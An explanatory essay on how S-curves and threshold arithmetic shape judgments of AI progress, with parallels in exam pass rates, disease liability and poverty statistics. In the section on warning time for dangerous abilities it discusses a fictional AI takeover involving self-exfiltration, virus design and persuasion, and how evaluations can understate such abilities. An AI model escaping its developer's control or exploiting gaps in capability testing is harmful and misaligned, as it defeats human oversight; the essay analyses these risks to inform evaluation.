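If observers mistake the flat part of the curve for a wide margin, forecasters should underestimate progress most when scores are low. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes the clearest example, a forecasting contest. In 2021 the best score on the MATH benchmark was 6.9%, and professional forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by the end of June 2022. The best score by then was 50.3%. Steinhardt, whose research group had made the benchmark, had thought the forecasters' longer-range predictions were surprisingly high.

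The table compares that forecast with four forecasts for the end of 2025 from a survey of 421 people. It uses the results that Epoch AI reports, and its last two columns give the gain in log-odds.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Expected gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 0.8 |
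| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.1 | 0.5 |

The worst underestimate came from the lowest starting score. But on MATH, the models' log-odds rose almost four times as much as forecasters expected, so even a forecaster who understood the S-curve perfectly would have needed to expect much faster progress. On Cybench, forecasters expected only half the actual gain, although the score was already in the steep part of the curve. Some of them thought AI companies would be reluctant to report high scores on a hacking test.

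FrontierMath is a better comparison because people answered the same forecasting question before and after its score rose from near zero. The best score was 2% until OpenAI announced o3, for which it reported about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast before the announcement was around 30% too low, and the median afterwards was around 10% too high. Forecasters seem to have extended whichever part of the curve they had just seen. Steinhardt's record is consistent with this. In mid-2022, when the MATH score was about 50%, Steinhardt predicted the following year's score, and the result fell near the middle of the predicted range.

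Other forecasts also tended to underestimate AI progress. In a 2022 tournament on global risks, superforecasters (people with excellent records on other subjects) gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*). AI reached that level in July 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions over the previous 18 months and again found that superforecasters, along with the general public, underestimated progress the most. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly.

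The grantmaker Open Philanthropy found that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers, but underestimated progress on benchmarks. Misreading the response curve would produce this pattern, but so would better training methods that get more from each unit of computing power.

Forecasters have also overestimated progress, most clearly on SWE-bench Verified. Some respondents to the 2025 survey argued that scores would soon near their ceiling because they had entered the steep part of the S-curve. AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, predicted 85% by the middle of 2025, but AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives the best actual score as 74.5%. The starting score was 72%, which was already past the steepest part of the curve. In Steinhardt's contest, progress was slower than predicted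 on a test of image recognition under deliberate interference. Participants in the 2022 tournament greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air by 2024, so a low starting figure does not guarantee a steep rise.

In that tournament, individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. A no-change rule is right in almost every year of AI's long approach to the human reference and badly wrong in the few years when AI crosses it, so a good average record is weak evidence that a forecaster would foresee a crossing.

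### Warning time for dangerous abilities

The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a story in which an AI system called Sable takes over the world. Sable combines several abilities, including copying itself out of its developer's control, designing viruses, persuading people and doing AI research. Critics, including the philosopher Will MacAskill, have objected that AI has so far improved gradually, so such abilities are unlikely to arrive with little warning.

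In 2026 some people who worry about AI takeover used the S-curve in their reply. They argue that a system gaining one IQ point a day could still go from sometimes outwitting people to reliably outwitting them in a fairly short time. They cite coding agents, which in their view went from somewhat useful in February 2025 to transforming software work that November, although the underlying progress was continuous. The dangerous abilities might arrive close together because they all depend on general intelligence. If one came later, the others would be even stronger by then. An AI system good at AI research could also speed up the rest.

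This answer counters the claim that gradual progress rules out sudden abilities, but it does not show that the abilities would come without warning. A system that *sometimes* outwits people is itself a warning. Testers also have more time if a takeover requires several abilities at once. Suppose it requires four, and the system has the same, independent chance of success at each.

| Chance of success at each ability | Chance of success at all four |
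|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% |
| 32% | 1% |
| 56% | 10% |
| 97% | 90% |

Testers who measured each ability separately would see each one reach a 10% success rate about 2.4 log-odds units before the combination did. If a crossing takes nine months, as in the coding example, that gives about five months' notice. Testers could get earlier notice by testing against weaker references, such as poorly defended computers, or by counting partial successes. Cybench's exercises, for instance, have subtasks that can serve as checkpoints, although the usual score counts only whole tasks.

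Several things could use up that time. Testers may not know which abilities to look for. A system with ten independent ways to reach the same end, each with a 1% chance of working, has almost a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. If attempts take little effort and failures go unnoticed, the danger begins far below parity, while the curve still looks flat. Where a single success would be a catastrophe, the crossing comes too late to serve as a warning.

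Tests can also understate a model's abilities. With the same Claude model, Pimpale and colleagues scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified using a simple set of tools, while the best public system scored 62%. They forecast that the simple set-up would reach 90% almost two years after the best one. If a developer tested for dangerous abilities with simple tools and outsiders later used better ones, the developer could lose all the warning that the S-curve allows.

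People may doubt that a crossing is near even when its approach is visible. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework rated a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as "high" risk if the model could either enable an expert to develop a novel threat or give meaningful help to someone with only basic training. The median respondent to the 2025 survey gave a 30% chance that the rating would rise to "high" by the end of the year, and it did. Many had argued that a model would find it hard to develop truly novel threats. They may well have been right, but GPT-5.2 seems to have met the condition about beginners.

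## Which human is the reference

A chess program that gains 50 Elo points a year takes about 15 years to go from usually losing to usually winning against one particular player. It takes about 42 years to climb from a beginner's rating of about 800 to the human record of 2882. Whether the program seems to overtake humans suddenly therefore depends on which humans it is compared with.

### From beginner to champion

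The *human range* is the span of skill from a beginner to the best person. Suppose the program starts at the bottom of the human range for chess in year 0. The table shows when it would reach three levels of success against four players.

| Opponent | Rating | Program scores 10% | Parity | Program scores 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 800 | before the start | year 0 | year 8 |
| Average player | 1500 | year 6 | year 14 | year 22 |
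| Professional | 2200 | year 20 | year 28 | year 36 |
| Highest-rated human | 2882 | year 34 | year 42 | year 49 |

Someone who followed only the program's games against the champion would see it win very few in the first three decades. By the end of that period, it would be beating most chess players.

When the reference is an average of many people, the crossing takes an intermediate time. In *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, a post for AI Impacts, Katja Grace (2015) put the standard deviation of human chess ratings at roughly 300 points. If the program met opponents drawn at random from a bell curve of that width, its score would take about 22 years to rise from 10% to 90%. The program would pass different opponents at different times, which lengthens the crossing just as varied questions do on a benchmark.

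AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to cross the human range. The period began in 1957 with the first complete chess program, which had a rating of about 800 according to an unsourced chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec. It ended in 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 and the top human, Kasparov, was rated 2851. Programs gained an average of 43 points a year over that period.

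The pace may have been uneven. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the leading program of 1984 was rated 1631. This implies gains of about 31 points a year before 1984 and 58 a year from then to 2006. Either progress sped up or the 1957 program was weaker than Moravec's chart suggests.

### Other games, photographs and eye disease

AI Impacts made similar estimates for other tasks, but the people at each end of the range differ a great deal.

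| Task | Lower reference | Upper reference | Dates | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | Beginner | World champion | about 1956 to 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | Beginner | Top-ranked player | before 1987 to 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | Recent learner | Strong professional | 1998 to 2018 | about 21 |
| Naming photographs | Median of five untrained people | Better of two trained people | 2012 to 2015 | 3 |
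| Detecting eye disease | Just below a specialist | Average specialist | 1996 to 2016 | 10 or 20 |

The dates for games are rough, especially the early ones. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates beginner-level play by a program to 1956, partly because IBM's share price reportedly rose after the company showed the program to shareholders. The end date is 1994, although the program Chinook never beat the world champion, Marion Tinsley, in a match. They drew six games that year before Tinsley withdrew because of illness.

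In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) relied on informed guesses for the early programs, which had not played in rated tournaments. For the end date, Grace used the same arithmetic as the Elo system. AlphaGo, made by the AI company DeepMind, beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. A version released that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version. If the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version should win more than half.

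The StarCraft figure depends on the rules. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional player MaNa, who had finished about 13th in that year's championship circuit. But *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) notes that AlphaStar compares less well with people when it is limited to human command speed.

AI crossed the human range in image classification in three years, much faster than in these other cases, but the range was also much narrower. The task was to name what a photograph showed, with five guesses allowed. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) took its lower reference from five people, the researchers and a few friends, who got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. The upper reference was an annotator who had practised on a few hundred images and got 94.9%. Few people do this task as a hobby or profession,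 so nobody knows how well a gifted person could do after ten years of training. The range in chess would also be narrow if we measured it from a first-time player to someone with a weekend's practice.

Progress was much slower in diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, although the first program started just below expert level. On average, 14 eye specialists detected 82% of cases and correctly cleared 95% of healthy eyes. The first program, in 1996, detected 88% of cases and cleared 84% of healthy eyes, so it found more cases than the specialists but raised more false alarms. Later programs often improved one figure at the expense of the other, until Google's reached 97.5% and 93.4% in 2016. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* gives the crossing time as around ten years, although 1996 and 2016 are twenty years apart.

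The choice of reference can also change how fast the same progress appears. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) cites a 1997 game in which the best Go program beat an 11-year-old who had given it a large head start. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion. The climb took about twenty years measured from the child's game, but six months measured from the last month in which no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. AlphaGo was also a real leap over earlier programs, so the choice of reference exaggerated a jump that was partly real.

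### The village idiot and Einstein

People who worry about advanced AI have argued for years over how wide the range of human intelligence is, because it affects how long AI would spend at roughly our level. In the essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, drew a scale of intelligence with a "village idiot" and Einstein almost side by side and a long line beyond them. He reasoned that both have the same brain structures, so the distance between them is tiny compared with the distance to a chimpanzee. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had seen the diagram at a conference in 2006 and thought Einstein should be far off to the right.

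The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the idea to timing in a TED talk, which CSER, a research centre on existential risk, excerpted in 2015. He expected that it would take many years of hard work to get AI to the level of a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then a village idiot, and that AI would pass the greatest physicists "a few moments later".

Grace took the opposite view. Grace pointed out that chess programs spent about four decades beating steadily better players, and that Go, poker and backgammon programs progressed in much the same way. If each narrow skill takes decades to go from poor to excellent by human standards, a general system that combines many such skills probably won't make the same progress suddenly.

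Grace also argued in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) that although a genius and an idiot may have nearly the same brain design, a genius isn't necessarily as easy to design. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* explains this by pointing to harmful mutations, which arise in every generation and which natural selection removes only gradually. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, however hard or easy the machine was to build. A brain-dead person has much the same brain architecture as a healthy one, but that doesn't make the step from the first to the second easy to engineer.

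I find no good reply to this in Yudkowsky's essay.

But AI Impacts accepts that we should expect people to differ widely whether minds are easy or hard to improve, so the differences are weak evidence about the pace of AI progress.

The history of games is better evidence, and it supports Grace's view over "a few moments", but games are a selected set of tasks. One reader of the Slate Star Codex post remarked that people stage contests with computers only where both sides have a chance, and that nobody holds one for compiling spreadsheets. Grace also mentioned arithmetic and some narrow perceptual tasks as cases where machines had passed people within years.

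Training is a more serious complication. A commenter on Grace's post pointed out that a chess champion differs from a beginner in practice as well as in general intelligence, and that people may choose competitive games partly because practice helps so much. People could therefore vary widely in chess skill but little in general ability, which is the subject of Yudkowsky's diagram, and data from games can't settle whether they do.

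Future systems might also improve faster than chess programs did. Grace estimated that a program gained only 30 to 60 Elo points when its computing power doubled, while doubling human brain size might add about 300. The second figure is based on a modest correlation between brain size and intelligence, and Grace called the steps behind it problematic.

Chess gives little support to the idea that the scale of intelligence extends far beyond Einstein. The human range covers 2,082 rating points, and Regan's estimate for perfect play is only about 720 points above the human record. However, frequent draws compress the top of the chess scale, and science has no obvious equivalent of perfect play.

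### Language models since 2023

In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to the scale Ho and colleagues had built for AI models, treating each group as if it were another model.

| Group | Estimated capability | When the best models reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 | late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | early 2024 |
| Expert in the subject | 2.54 | 2025 |
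| Committee of experts | 2.97 | close in early 2026 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | forecast for October 2027 |

The lab puts GPT-5 at 2.81. Claude Fable 5.2 is 24 index points higher, which converts roughly to one unit on the lab's scale. That would place it near 3.8, well above the committee.

On these figures, models went from average to expert in about three years and would need about five to reach the top performers. In chess, going from an average player's rating to the human record takes about 28 years at 50 points a year. Language models seem to be crossing the human range much faster, at least on technical and scientific questions. Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated the distance, but he described it as less than 7% of AI's 75-year history. That is also about five years, which is much longer than "a few moments".

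The human data in this comparison are limited. The estimate for top performers rests on two scores, one from a leading player at identifying where photographs were taken and one from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The lab also left out eight of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense. When these were included, average people ranked above experts, because the average people had mainly taken tests that are easy for humans while the experts had taken hard ones.

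Language models have also climbed quickly in competitive programming. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, once listed a language model as scoring in the bottom 5% of human competitors on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. It now lists OpenAI's o3 as beating 99.9% of them. The earlier entry seems to describe a model from 2023, so the climb would have taken about two years. Both figures compare models with people who enter programming contests, so even the bottom 5% can program.

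### How a human score gets made

Researchers build a human baseline by giving people the same test as the AI system and summarising their results. The date when the system matches that baseline depends on who takes the test, under what conditions, and how the researchers summarise the results.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the test's makers reported a score of 81.2% for experts in the relevant subjects, while experts whom OpenAI recruited scored 69.7%. A model at 75% would be below expert level by the first figure and above it by the second. Other baselines are based on little or no measurement. The 40% that the lab uses for a skilled generalist on the MATH benchmark comes from one computer science student, and the expert score of 89.8% on the MMLU exam is an estimate by the exam's makers.

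Combining people's results raises the human reference score. On the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, individual crowd workers averaged 77%, while a panel scored 98% when a puzzle counted as solved if at least two members solved it. Majority voting also raises the score. If five people each answer a two-choice question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. That is a gain of 1.4 units of log-odds, about a third of a crossing.

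The human score also depends on time limits, tools and experience. On FrontierMath it is 35%, the share of problems that at least one of several teams solved in four and a half hours with internet access. On OSWorld, students who did not know the software scored 72.4%. The best AI result of 2025, 72.6%, was therefore level with newcomers rather than with people who use those programs every day.

The choice of reference human also affects time horizons. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people who knew the field but had no background on the particular task. Someone who already knew the code might be much quicker. If such people needed a third of the time, every horizon measured in their time would be a third as long. At METR's doubling time of 196 days, models would then reach any given horizon about ten months later.

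Poorly motivated participants make a machine look better. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a test of behaviour in strategic games, planned a baseline of 50 crowd workers, each paid by the hour for 10 to 12 hours of play, and lists the lack of a performance bonus as a limitation. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed studies of people making decisions with AI and found that 41 of 88 papers mentioned only base pay, and that researchers seldom explained how they chose the amount.

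Two proposals would make human baselines easier to interpret. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous biological and chemical abilities, developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. Developers must also justify any summary of the human scores other than the mean or the measure they used for the model. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education under the same conditions as the AI. Such a sample would give a consistent reference for ordinary ability, but would be of little help in judging when a system matches a chemist at chemistry.

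Weaker references are often missing. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that developers test some systems only against experts. Nobody records the years in which such a system passes beginners and then average people, so its first good result against an expert seems sudden.

### Professionals' work as the reference

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) uses experienced professionals as the reference for OpenAI's test of office work. The test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task takes an expert seven hours, according to the paper. Epoch AI reports that another expert in the field compares the professional's document, spreadsheet or presentation with the model's, without knowing which is which, and records a win,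 a tie or a loss.

In the original GDPval results, graders judged Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Arora (2025) reports in *GDPVAL* that the figure for GPT-5.2 was 70.9% by December 2025. Arora calls this a win rate, but it appears to include ties. The *GDPval* leaderboard run by Mercor, a data company, now shows a top score of 79.9% on the 220 public tasks, which may not be comparable with the earlier figures.

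Ties change the score that marks parity. If a fifth of comparisons end in a tie, a model exactly as good as the professionals wins 40% and loses 40%, so its combined rate of wins and ties is 60%. A model with a combined rate of 50% would still be behind.

Patwardhan and colleagues found that the best models were improving roughly linearly. We would expect this near parity, where an S-curve is almost straight, and the mixture of occupations should straighten it further. The paper describes win rate as having no upper limit, because testers can replace the human work with work from ever stronger models, but the reference would then no longer be fixed.

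Results also vary widely between kinds of work, which the overall figure doesn't show. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons on PowerPoint files but only 14% on plain text. Clients could therefore have thought the same model nearly level with a professional or far behind, depending on whether they needed slides or plain text.

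## The same arithmetic in exams, inherited disease and poverty statistics

Exam boards, geneticists and economists all draw a line through a population and count the people on one side of it. If everyone moves steadily towards the line, the count follows an S-curve much like a chess program's win rate. The three fields differ in how well they can observe the movement. A survey can record a household's income without using a poverty line, but nobody can measure a person's predisposition to kidney stones except by counting who gets them.

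### A population moving past a line

Suppose exam scores follow a bell curve and the pass mark never changes. Each year the average score rises by 0.1 standard deviations, while the spread stays the same. If the average is *d* standard deviations above the pass mark (negative if it is below), then

share passing = Φ(d)

where Φ is the function from Thurstone's model.

| Average relative to the pass mark | Share passing | Gain over the following year |
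|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.3% | 0.6 points |
| −1 | 15.9% | 2.5 points |
| 0 | 50.0% | 4.0 points |
| +1 | 84.1% | 2.3 points |
| +2 | 97.7% | 0.5 points |

Every pupil improves by the same amount in every row. The climb from 1% to 10% takes about ten and a half years, and the climb from 10% to 90% takes almost 26 more.

The width of the crossing here depends on how much the pupils' scores differ, whereas in chess it depends on how much each side's play varies from game to game. If the scores were half as spread out and rose by the same number of marks a year, the crossing would take 13 years.

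### Percent proficient

No Child Left Behind, a US federal law signed in 2002, made states test their pupils regularly and report the percentage who were "proficient". Each state chose its own test and its own cut score. The education researcher Andrew Ho (2008), in *The problem with “proficiency”*, argued that these percentages give an unrepresentative picture of trends in scores, of gaps between groups and of changes in those gaps. (This is not the Ho whose team put AI benchmarks on one scale.)

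The table above shows why equal gains can produce different trends in pass rates. If three states have identical pupils who all gain 0.2 standard deviations, a state with its cut score at the old average reports a rise of 8 percentage points. A state with a cut score one standard deviation lower reports a rise of 4 points, and one with a cut score 1.5 standard deviations above the old average reports 3.

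For gaps between groups, even the direction of change can depend on the cut score. In the invented example below, group A's average starts 0.8 standard deviations above group B's, and both groups then gain half a standard deviation.

| Cut score | When | Group A passing | Group B passing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Before | 78.8% | 50.0% | 28.8 points |
| Low | After | 90.3% | 69.1% | 21.2 points |
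| High | Before | 21.2% | 5.5% | 15.7 points |
| High | After | 38.2% | 13.6% | 24.6 points |

The gap in average scores never changed, but group B would seem to be catching up if judged by the low cut score and falling behind if judged by the high one.

The continuous quantity here is the test score, and the states already had one for every pupil who sat the test. They could therefore look at the whole distribution of scores, as Andrew Ho recommended, without collecting new data. A test score is still only an estimate of what a pupil knows, often made with item response theory, and equal gains at different points on the scale need not represent equal amounts of learning. The cut score adds a further distortion, which anyone with the scores can remove.

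Cut scores can also change what schools do. A school that gets credit only when a pupil passes has most to gain from coaching pupils just below the cut score. If schools do this, the pass rate rises faster than the average score, and the model of a whole population moving together no longer applies.

People were slow to stop using changes in proficiency rates as evidence. *If Your Evidence Is Changes In Proficiency Rates*, a post from the Shanker Institute, an education-policy organisation, describes how Arne Duncan, then US Secretary of Education, cited rising rates as "preliminary evidence" for a programme of school grants. District officials used such changes to defend their reforms, and critics used them to attack the same reforms. The post concludes that year-to-year changes in these rates are not valid evidence about schools or policies at all. The arithmetic alone supports the weaker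 conclusion that a higher rate does mean a larger share of pupils scored above the cut-off, but is a poor guide to how much they improved or to what happened to everyone else.

### Liability to disease

Anyone who assumes a bell curve can convert a pass rate back into standard deviations. The rises from 2.3% to 2.9% and from 50% to 54% then both equal 0.1 standard deviations. Education officials rarely need this conversion because they have the scores, but it is useful to geneticists who study all-or-none traits, since they usually have only the percentages.

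In 1934 the geneticist Sewall Wright tried to explain why some guinea pigs have an extra toe. *How do stochastic processes and genetic threshold effects explain incomplete penetrance* recounts that the share of animals with the toe differed between inbred strains, and that animals in the same strain could differ even though they were genetically almost identical. Wright proposed that a strain's genes put its animals nearer to or further from a threshold. What he called chance, together with differences in the womb such as position and blood supply, then carried some of them over it. *Phenotypic heterogeneity in human genetic diseases* traces the threshold idea to Richard Goldschmidt in 1927.

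In *The inheritance of liability to certain diseases*, Falconer (1965) turned the idea into a method for human disease. *Liability* is a hypothetical graded quantity that combines a person's inborn tendency to develop a disease with all the outside circumstances that make it more or less likely. The disease occurs in everyone above a fixed threshold of liability and in no one below it. If 5% of a population has the disease, the average person is 1.6 standard deviations below the threshold, compared with 0.8 if 20% has it.

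Falconer applied the method to kidney stones. Among 1,473 close relatives of people without stones, 6 had stones, or 0.4%. Among 1,437 close relatives of patients, 36 did, or 2.5%. On a bell curve, those percentages put the first group an average of 2.65 standard deviations below the threshold and the second group 1.96 below it, a difference of 0.69. Because so few people get stones, the patients must average about 2.96 standard deviations above the general population. The relatives therefore share about 23% of the patients' excess liability. Falconer doubled this figure because parents, children and siblings have half their genes in common. This gave a heritability of 46%, with a standard error of 9. Heritability here is the share of the variation in liability that comes from the summed effects of individual genes.

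Falconer also worked out what a heritability of 50% would look like for diseases of different frequencies. The last column of the table below follows from the same formula.

| Population affected | Close relatives affected | Difference | Ratio | Relatives' shift in liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 points | 10 | 0.84 standard deviations |
| 1% | 5% | 4 points | 5 | 0.67 standard deviations |
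| 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2 | 0.44 standard deviations |

Heredity is equally strong in all three rows. A doctor would think it mattered least for the rarest disease if they compared differences in risk, but most if they compared ratios. Relatives' liability shifts most for the rarest disease, because only people with extreme liability get it, yet that shift adds the fewest cases.

Falconer's data on peptic ulcers come closest to showing a population drifting steadily towards a threshold. The share of men affected was 0.8% at about age 20, 2.5% at 30, 4.6% at 40 and 7.4% at 50. Falconer converted these shares into liability and described a regular linear rise up to about 50, in women as well as men. The successive gains for men were somewhat uneven, at 0.45, 0.27 and 0.24 standard deviations, but the figure for the youngest group rests on four cases, so the data can't rule out a linear rise.

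In 1965 nobody could check liability independently, and Falconer defined it on whatever scale makes it normally distributed. This is harmless for a single population, but comparing two populations also requires assuming that liability is equally spread out in both. Falconer admitted that this would probably not always hold, and the resulting error can be large. If the relatives of unaffected people had kept the same average liability but had a 20% larger standard deviation, about 1.4% of them would have had kidney stones instead of 0.4%.

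Epoch AI's capability index has much the same limitation. It is built from benchmark scores, so those scores can't independently prove that its curve has the right shape.

A model of this kind can still make testable predictions. Pyloric stenosis, a narrowing of the stomach's outlet in infants, affects about 0.5% of boys and 0.1% of girls. If girls need more liability than boys to be affected, then affected girls should come from families with more of it, and their brothers and sons should be at especially high risk. Of those brothers and sons, 17% had the condition, compared with 5% of the brothers and sons of affected boys. If boys' relatives were at higher risk simply because boys are, the pattern would have been the reverse.

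The numerical fit is looser. Falconer's four estimates of heritability, one for each pairing of sexes, ranged from 64% to 97%, and he judged that they agreed reasonably well. The highest and lowest are about two and a half standard errors apart, but those standard errors are somewhat too small because he had to treat the population figures as exact.

Breeding experiments add a different kind of support. *Selective breeding modifies mef2ca mutant incomplete penetrance* describes work on zebrafish with a mutation that gives some of them an extra piece of bone. The researchers bred one strain in which the bone was common and another in which it was rare. The strains differed by 2.6 standard deviations of liability, about enough to raise the share affected from 10% to 90%. This shows that breeders can move a population past the threshold, but it doesn't measure liability separately, because the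 researchers calculated the 2.6 from the percentage of fish affected in each strain. They also concluded that relatively few genes were probably responsible, which makes a smooth bell curve less certain.

Molecular biology may eventually provide the missing measurement. *Phenotypic heterogeneity in human genetic diseases* argues that many conditions appear when the amount or activity of a critical molecule falls below a certain level. For a disease that works this way, a laboratory could measure the molecule in people above and below that level. The threshold would be part of the biological process itself, like the critical point of a nuclear reactor.

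Geneticists deal with the distortion by converting percentages into liability, doing the arithmetic there and converting back. Falconer gave the example of a woman whose sister has a son with a club foot. He had estimated a heritability of 70% from closer relatives, and used it to calculate that a son of hers would have about a 1 in 250 chance of the condition, compared with about 1 in 600 for all boys in his data.

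The method's estimates can be too high because families share diets and infections as well as genes. *The inheritance of liability to diseases with variable age of onset* (Falconer, 1967) also reported that a mistaken assumption had made the original version unreliable for twins. *The multifactorial model for the inheritance of liability to disease* (Curnow, 1972) replaced the sharp threshold with a probability of disease that depends on an underlying quantity. If that probability rises smoothly, the result is the same as a sharp threshold plus random noise, as in Thurstone's model.

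### Incomes and the poverty line

Household surveys record what people earn or spend, so economists can track changes across a whole population and count how many people cross a line. The most common measure of poverty is the headcount, the share of people whose income is below a fixed poverty line. This share falls as incomes rise, so its S-curve slopes downward.

Bourguignon (2004), in *The Poverty-Growth-Inequality Triangle*, presents it as a picture. Plot the number of people at each income, with income on a logarithmic scale. The headcount is the area to the left of the poverty line. If every income grows by the same percentage, the whole curve slides to the right without changing shape. When the logarithms of incomes follow a bell curve, which economists call a log-normal distribution,

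share poor = Φ((ln z − m) / σ)

where *z* is the poverty line, *m* is the average of log income and σ is its spread. Growth of 3% a year adds about 0.03 to *m* each year.

Bourguignon, then the World Bank's chief economist, compared two hypothetical countries in which incomes grow by 3% a year for ten years. In a poor country with moderate inequality, poverty falls from 50% to 35%. In a middle-income country with high inequality, modelled on Mexico, it falls from 20% to a little over 13%. The countries differ in both the position of the poverty line and the level of inequality, but the formula can be used to separate their effects. The table gives the fall in the poverty rate after ten years. Inequality is measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all incomes are equal and 1 when one person has everything.

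| Starting headcount | Gini of 0.40 | Gini of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.5 points | 10.9 points |
| 20% | 9.3 points | 6.8 points |

Higher inequality spreads incomes out, so fewer people are close enough to the poverty line for a given amount of growth to lift them over it. Heltberg (2002), in *The Poverty Elasticity of Growth*, pointed out that reducing inequality therefore cuts poverty at a given level of income and also makes later growth more effective at reducing it.

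Because incomes are observable, researchers can test the effect of the poverty line on real populations. In *On the poverty–growth elasticity*, Arndt, Mahrt and Schimanski (2017) used data from three African countries to simulate a 5% rise in every household's consumption, and counted the poor at two poverty lines. The elasticity in the last column is the percentage fall in the headcount for each 1% of growth.

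| Country | Poverty line | Poor before | Poor after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | Lower | 23.0% | 19.5% | 3.0 |
| Ethiopia | Higher | 65.3% | 61.5% | 1.2 |
| Madagascar | Lower | 42.5% | 39.8% | 1.3 |
| Madagascar | Higher | 71.4% | 69.0% | 0.7 |
| Malawi | Lower | 24.6% | 22.1% | 2.0 |
| Malawi | Higher | 67.7% | 64.8% | 0.9 |

Moving the poverty line changes the elasticity within each country by a factor of about two, even though the households and the growth are the same. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Between 1999 and 2005, the poverty headcount fell by 1.5% in China and 1.1% in sub-Saharan Africa for each 1% of economic growth, which makes growth in China look better for the poor. In percentage points, however, each 1% of growth cut the headcount by 0.4 in China and 0.6 in sub-Saharan Africa. China's proportional fall was larger partly because its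 headcount was lower to begin with.

Klasen and Misselhorn, in *Determinants of the Growth Semi-Elasticity of Poverty Reduction*, had already recommended using percentage points. Arndt and colleagues agree, but go a little too far in saying that this removes any dependence on the initial poverty rate. The falls in their table are similar, from 2.4 to 3.8 points, but all six headcounts start between 23% and 71%, where the S-curve is steep. On the log-normal curve, growth that lowers a headcount of 25% by three points lowers a headcount of 5% by only about one point. A country that had nearly eliminated poverty would seem to benefit less and less from growth, even if every household's income kept rising at the same rate.

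Economists disagree about the exact curve. *The Role of Inequality for Poverty Reduction*, a World Bank paper using data from 135 countries, found that the log-normal shape approximates the link between growth and poverty well. Bresson (2011), in *Poverty*, fitted fifteen possible shapes to 1,842 income distributions and concluded that the log-normal was not appropriate and usually exaggerated the effect of growth. This dispute doesn't affect the S-shape, because any distribution with a single hump gives a headcount that falls slowly at first, fastest as the hump passes the poverty line, and slowly again afterwards. In the early 1990s Nanak Kakwani derived formulas for the effect of growth that don't assume any particular shape.

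Actual poverty often falls by less than Kakwani's formulas imply. *Growth Elasticities of Poverty Reduction* attributes this to rising inequality, measurement errors, differences between surveys and national accounts, and changing definitions of poverty. Ethiopia between 1981 and 1995 is an extreme case. By Bourguignon's account, growth alone would have cut the poverty headcount by about 31%, but changes in the distribution raised it by 37%, so poverty rose. *The growth elasticity of poverty* (2024), another World Bank paper, examined 575 periods of growth and found that less of the growth in African economies reached household consumption. Using economic output as the underlying quantity would therefore have overstated how fast those populations were moving towards the poverty line.

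The effect of the poverty line is about as well established as anything in this subject, because it follows from counting people whose incomes are on record. Forecasting poverty is much harder, because nobody knows how incomes will change or whether they will change together.

The poverty line itself can also move. In its *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025), the World Bank raised its international line from $2.15 a day to $3.00, following new data on prices in different countries. According to the Indian government's *India's Poverty Story Transformed* (2025), the new line alone would have added 226 million people to the world's extreme poor, but better survey data from India reduced the net increase to 125 million. In 2025, the World Bank revised the global poverty rate for 2022 from 9.0% to 10.5%.

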